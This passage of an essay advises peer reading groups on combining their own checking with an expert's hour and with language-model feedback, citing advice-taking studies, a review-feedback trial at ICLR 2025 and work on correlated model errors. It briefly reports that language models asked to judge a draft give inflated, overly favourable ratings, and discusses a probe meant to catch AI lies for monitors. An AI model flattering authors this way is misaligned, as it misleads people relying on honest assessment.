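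The critics then ran three experiments of their own, with 303 pairs and 194 individuals, reported in Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2019), *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*. The first repeated the original questions, and pairs gave advice a weight of 22%, compared with 34% for individuals. Across all three, individuals missed the true percentages by 16.2 points on average, pairs who talked at once by 15.3, and pairs who wrote down separate estimates before talking by 14.2. Both kinds of pair resisted advice about equally. They seem to have assumed that working together made them more accurate, without noticing when talking too early had lost them most of that benefit. Greater confidence explained only about a tenth of the difference in how pairs and individuals used advice, so telling a group to be humble may not help much.

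Schultze and colleagues propose that if individuals give advice a weight of *w*, a group of *N* people should give it a weight of (1/(*N* + 1)) × (*w*/0.5). For eight people and a *w* of 30%, this comes to under 7%. They tested only pairs, though, and the advice in all these experiments was a number without reasons, from somebody who knew no more than the people receiving it. An expert who explains their reasons should have more influence, so the 7% doesn't predict how much weight a reading group would give an expert's advice.

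Having to agree may be part of why groups discount outside advice. Larson, Tindale and Yoon (2020), in *Advice taking by groups*, gave advice to individuals and two-person teams on 15 general-knowledge questions. They required half the teams to agree on an answer before receiving the advice and prevented the other half from agreeing. They expected that teams would discount advice more than individuals did if they had already agreed, and less if their members still held rather different opinions. They report support for most of their five hypotheses, and suggest that seeking consensus makes people want to regard a question as closed.

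Hearing the expert first would avoid this, but newcomers already tend to defer, and they may then never find out what they would have thought on their own. Students in the 2011 genetics experiment also learned most when they discussed a question before the instructor explained it.

A group can get most of both advantages if members write down their views alone, discuss them without trying to agree, and then hear the expert while they still disagree. A second reason to write before discussing is that *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (Minson, Mueller and Larrick, 2017) found that pairs who talked without first making separate estimates were less accurate because they considered a narrower range of answers. The paper recommends forming independent judgements first, then using discussion to remove extremely large errors.

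### What peers should check first

The seven invented readers of the probe draft raised about nine objections on average, and six of these were mistaken. If the expert spent five minutes on each objection, they would take 45 minutes of an hour, including 30 minutes on the mistaken ones.

Peers can do much of the checking before the expert sees the draft. They should redo the arithmetic, check that the numbers in the text match those in the tables, and spend half an hour searching for earlier work. The author should answer each objection in writing. Some objections will lead to corrections, and critics will withdraw others after reading the reply. The expert then needs to consider only the objections still in dispute, but the others should stay in the file because peers can also agree on a wrong answer.

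The author should write half a page on how they made and split the data, and attach the code. A peer using Kapoor and Narayanan's list of questions may find any data leakage in these before the expert does.

### An hour on the probe draft

Suppose the peers have corrected 91% to 86% and pointed out that lies told on request may differ from real deception. They haven't noticed the leak or found von Klinski and colleagues' paper. They still disagree about whether a probe that does no better than chance on an early layer proves that the information is absent. A researcher who has trained probes offers to spend an hour with them.

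| Minutes | What the expert does | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Reads the draft and the data note alone, before seeing the peers' comments | The leak, and the published tests that earlier probes failed |
| 20–30 | Reads the disputed objections and gives a view on each | That the objection about the early layer is a false correction |
| 30–45 | Plans a new test with the author | That the data contain too few questions |
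| 45–55 | Discusses who would use the detector | That people who monitor AI systems need to catch lies nobody requested |
| 55–60 | Explains to the group how they noticed the leak | What to look for in the next draft |

The expert reads the draft before seeing the peers' list of problems, because the list would direct the expert's attention to problems the group already knows about. The group most needs the expert to find mistakes that aren't on the list.

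Experience is hardest to replace in the third part of the hour. To repair the leak, the author has to split the 200 questions before rephrasing the answers, with 160 for training and 40 for testing. That still gives 200 test sentences, but they amount to only about 40 independent results if the probe tends to get all five versions of an answer right or all five wrong. A peer might miss this and think the problem solved. The margin of error on a score of *p* from *n* independent results is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 86%, this is about 5 percentage points with 200 results and 11 with 40. With 40 results, a word-based classifier that scored 84% would be behind by less than one question, so the author couldn't claim that the probe had beaten it. To fix this, the author needs to add new questions rather than more rephrasings.

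The expert can also miss things. Experienced reviewers in the BMJ's tests found only about three in ten of the major errors, even without a 20-minute limit. If the group can get only an hour of the expert's time, it may do better to use 15 minutes before the author collects any data and the other 45 on the draft. In the early session, the expert could prevent the leak with one sentence and mention the earlier paper before the author repeats earlier mistakes.

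### Language models as an extra reviewer

Unlike a volunteer expert, a language model can read a whole draft at any hour. The largest recent trial of model feedback in reviewing gave the feedback to reviewers instead of authors. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about half of the nearly 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference, to receive feedback. Their system used five instances of a Claude model from June 2024. Two drafted comments, and the others merged, checked and formatted them. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.

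Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Researchers who didn't know which version was which judged the revised reviews clearer and more informative. Revised reviews grew by 80 words on average, but people who choose to revise are probably more diligent anyway. The fairer comparison, between everyone assigned to receive feedback and everyone who wasn't, shows a difference of only 14 words.

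The trial shows that a model can get people to express their criticism better. Thakkar and colleagues chose not to design the system to add new criticisms, and they didn't measure whether reviewers found more errors. The closest equivalent for a peer group would be to run members' comments through a model before the author sees them, so that a vague comment like "your numbers look off" becomes a claim somebody can check. The feedback cost about 50 cents per review, and the code is public.

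Asking a model to judge the draft itself is riskier. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) warns of inflated ratings and technical biases, particularly when models write full reviews or work without safeguards. An author who asks "Is this good?" may therefore get an overly favorable answer. The author would probably get a more useful answer by sharing the code that generated the data and asking for the three most likely ways the test score could be misleading. Neither a model nor a person could detect the leak without the code or the data note.

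In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how independent a second opinion from another model would be. They compared 71 models' answers on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

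Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, in which case the models were right. But shared errors can mislead someone who uses one model to check another. In the same study, a model acting as judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. As with Condorcet's voters, adding more models didn't help when they shared a misconception. These were multiple-choice questions, and models may share fewer mistakes when they comment freely on a draft, but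 there is little reason to count three chatbots as three independent reviewers.

The same applies to members who each consult a chatbot at home. Suppose six of eight members ask the same chatbot before a call whether a probe's failure on an early layer proves that the information is absent, and all six get the incorrect answer "yes". On the call, they repeat this answer in their own words. The other two may then give up a correct objection because a large majority seems to have reached the answer independently. The six also become more confident, as Koriat's pairs did when they agreed, although they all relied on one source.

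Members can reduce this risk by writing down their own objections before they ask a model, and by saying which of their points came from the model. They should raise an objection from a model only if they can defend it themselves, by pointing to a passage or repeating a calculation. One or two members could agree not to use a model for that draft.

Some experts also use language models to help draft their reviews. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10.6% of reviewers for the 2024 conference did so. A group that gets written comments from an outside expert could ask whether a model helped write them, or ask the expert to go through the draft live.
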